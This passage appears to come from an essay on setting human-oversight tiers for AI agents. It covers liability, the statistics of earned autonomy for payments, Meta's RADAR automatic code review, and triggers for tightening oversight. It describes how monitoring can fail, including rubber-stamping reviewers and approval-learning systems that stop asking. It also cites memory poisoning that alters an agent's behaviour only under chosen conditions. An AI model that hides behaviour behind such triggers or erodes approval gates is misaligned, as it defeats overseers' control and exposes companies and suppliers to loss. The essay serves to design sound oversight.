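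Users understand the task, but they are often in a hurry. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own standing rules stopped less overreach than those who judged every action. Making users responsible for approval can also be unfair to them. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, warning that an overseer may become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. A clerk who has eight seconds to review each request shouldn't be held responsible for how many bad requests they miss if the company never measured that rate.

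The deploying organisation is usually best placed to set the tiers because it bears much of the loss and can pay for better checks. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Dutch data protection authority warned in February 2026 that an organisation remains fully accountable for the data protection risks of the agents it deploys. But the organisation needs information from the developer, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gap between what the two know. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that under the Act the deployer supplies the overseers, but they can't be effective unless the provider has designed the system for them.

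Outsiders usually have no say in setting the tiers. Nobody asked the Philadelphia police whether an agent could fill in their tip form, or the gym customer whether an agent could take their place on a waiting list. Nannini and colleagues note that when an agent emails someone or changes their account, that person may not even know an AI was involved. They add that identifying and notifying everyone affected is hard when the agent has many tools.

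This matters because a company that counts only its own losses will review too little. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of wrongly cancelling an order for fresh food. The mistake would cost the company $200 and the supplier $5,000, and a $5 review would catch half of such mistakes. On average, each review would save the company only $1, so the company skips it. If the company also counted the supplier's loss, the expected saving would be $26, and the review would be worth its $5 cost.

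Product liability law may shift some of this cost back. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that the new EU directive gives claimants access to evidence and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes one too hard to prove. But the directive compensates individuals, mainly for injury, damaged property and lost data, so the food supplier would probably have to rely on its contract.

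It makes sense for the developer to set a minimum level of oversight that no customer can switch off, and for the company using the agent to set the tiers above it. Users could ask for more oversight but not less. Outsiders could have a contact address for complaints and a person with the power to pause the agent in response. Within the company, a team that would save time under a looser tier shouldn't be the only one to approve it.

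### What a thousand clean payments prove

Many people would require human approval for everything an agent does at first, then relax the rule as the agent proves reliable, as managers do with new employees. This seems reasonable for frequent, low-stakes actions, but the statistics are discouraging for large payments.

Suppose the agent has a true failure rate p and its payments are independent trials. The chance of n clean payments in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

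(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

(This is the same rule of thumb as for the sampled reads, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) After a thousand clean payments, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If a failure loses the whole amount, the expected loss on each $50,000 payment could be as high as $150. A $20 phone call that catches 90% of bad payments would prevent up to $135 of that loss, so the company should keep making the call. The true rate is probably lower than 0.3%, but even at 0.1% the call would prevent $45.

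The company can work out how long a record it needs. The call stops being worthwhile when p × amount × 0.9 is less than $20.

| Payment | Failure rate below which the call isn't worth $20 | Clean payments needed |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 4.4% | About 70 |
| $5,000 | 0.44% | About 700 |
| $50,000 | 0.044% | About 6,800 |
| $400,000 | 0.0056% | About 54,000 |

At ten large payments a day, the agent would need nearly two years to earn autonomy for $50,000 payments and about 15 years for $400,000 payments. A company willing to take more risk could use a less cautious bound, but the required record would still grow in proportion to the amount. Earned autonomy therefore works best for smaller payments, which might not have justified a call in the first place.

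### When a good record is misleading

The formula assumes independent trials, but payments often aren't independent. If the agent had paid 50 recurring bills 20 times each, the thousand payments might provide little more evidence than 50 independent trials. The upper bound would then be about 6%.

A record also counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. Suppose a tired reviewer who would catch only 5% of bad payments approved all 1,000 payments in the record. The failure rate could again be as high as 6%. Later complaints from suppliers may reveal some of the missed failures, but a high approval rate can't show that the agent is safe.

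Some software already learns from approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes Hedwig, a system that uses developers' decisions and feedback to adjust when a coding agent asks for input. If a tired developer approves requests without checking them, Hedwig might learn to stop asking. A company that wants to use past decisions to relax oversight should count only those where someone checked the facts, for example by phoning the supplier.

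The company should also count mistakes in what the agent proposed, including those a person stopped. If a person stopped four bad payments out of a thousand, the company lost nothing, but without the gate it would have lost money on all four.

An agent's record on low-stakes actions is weak evidence of how it will handle high-stakes ones. Ten thousand correct $40 payments to familiar suppliers may not include a case in which a new account number arrived by email. Large payments also attract more attackers, who have no reason to use their best methods on a $40 payment. Nannini and colleagues cite research on memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what an agent has stored and changes its behaviour only under particular conditions, so the agent's record could be perfect until those conditions arise.

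Updates cause a further problem, because a new model may have a different failure rate, and a change in the agent's instructions, tools or stored memory can matter as much. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving a version of the agent's tools, memory and rules at regular intervals, and monitoring its behaviour against a baseline. Without saved versions, a company can't distinguish ordinary variation from a real change. Nannini and colleagues consider an agent's choice among documented tools normal, but continued learning or unexpected new strategies may call for a new assessment.

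Suppose the developer replaces the model every three months. At ten large payments a day, each version makes about 900 of them, so the upper bound never falls below about 0.33%. No version would qualify for autonomy on $50,000 payments by its record alone. Restarting from zero may be too strict after a minor update. The company can also recover some of the evidence by running the new version on past invoices without letting it pay, though those invoices won't include new kinds of scams.

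### Meta's automatic code review

Meta has applied earned autonomy to changes to its software. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves low-risk changes without waiting for a human reviewer. By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into the code.

A change written by AI passes through several checks. Fixed rules first send some kinds of code to a person, including code covered by US financial-reporting law. A statistical model then scores how likely the change is to cause an incident in a live product. Next, an AI reviewer reads the change and must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that it is safe. After approval there is a delay, during which a person can still reject the change.

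Meta grants autonomy to each "runbook", a prepared prompt for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. To qualify, a runbook needs 60 days without an incident, few reversals, few human rejections and a minimum number of completed changes. A runbook with a strong record can submit the safest 50% of changes for automatic approval, compared with 20% for others. Meta can treat identical changes from two runbooks differently if one runbook has a history of reversals.

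There is also a daily cap on each runbook, from 10 changes up to 2,000. The 3/n rule shows why the cap matters. Ten changes a day for 60 days gives 600 trials, so a perfect record would still allow an incident rate of 0.5%. If Meta raised the cap to 2,000 at once, that rate would mean ten incidents a day. (The other filters should reduce the risk, and this is the upper bound, not a forecast.)

The changes that RADAR reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. These figures show that a large company can run such a system without an obvious rise in incidents, but not that automatic review is safer than human review, because RADAR handles only changes of low to medium complexity and sends the riskier ones to people. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random.

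Sorting changes by risk can by itself produce a large gap in incident rates. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would cause only 40% of incidents, so their incident rate would be less than one-thirteenth of the flagged group's, even if nobody reviewed anything. A fairer test would take changes that qualify for RADAR, send a random half to human reviewers and compare the results.

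Meta later doubled the share of changes that could pass the risk score, from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report that this did not visibly reduce safety. But their incident and reversal rates cover all 535,290 reviewed changes together, so readers can't compare the periods before and after the increase.

In the study, each organisation within Meta can choose its own threshold, so "low risk" can mean different things in two parts of the same company. One organisation effectively switched off the risk score for changes by automated tools and relied on the AI reviewer instead, which may be a sound decision for its code.

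Some of Meta's methods would suit an accounts agent. The company could keep separate records for office supplies and freight, raise the limits in steps, and cap the daily total while the record is short. It could also copy the fixed exclusions, so that the agent could never change a supplier's bank details or its own limits, however good its record. But the company should give the accounts agent autonomy more slowly than Meta does, because Meta can reverse a faulty change and release new code gradually, whereas a payment to a thief may be gone within a day.

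### What should tighten a tier again

Meta can pause automatic approval for a kind of change that causes an incident, and it permanently blocks some runbooks. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that unusual behaviour or accumulating cost should trigger a human review before anyone has confirmed harm. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk will have to suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities.

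For the accounts agent, a company might write down the triggers in advance:

| What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|
| A payment reaches the wrong account | Holds all payments until someone finds the cause |
| The payment log and the bank's record disagree | Pauses payments that same day |
| The model, instructions or tools change | Returns to the starting limits and begins a new count |
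| Spending or the mix of suppliers looks unusual | Lowers the limit and alerts the finance team |
| The number of payments doubles | Reviews the limit |
| Six months pass without a review | Returns to the previous, stricter limit |

The last row prevents a temporary permission from becoming permanent because nobody looked at it again, as happened with the Treasury's cash threshold.

After one failure in a thousand payments, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 0.47%. The company should also consider what kind of failure it was. Paying a $40 bill twice calls for a better check for duplicates. Sending $40 to a stranger's account is more serious, because the same weakness could let through a $400,000 payment.

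A program should be able to tighten a tier immediately, but loosening one should require a person and fresh evidence, because loosening a tier by mistake usually does more harm. An unnecessary pause delays some bills for a few hours, while an unnecessary permission can lose the money. Tightening can still backfire if it sends hundreds of extra requests to the same two reviewers, who may then miss the one that matters. If the company doesn't have enough people to review the extra actions properly, it should reduce the number of actions the agent may take until it does.
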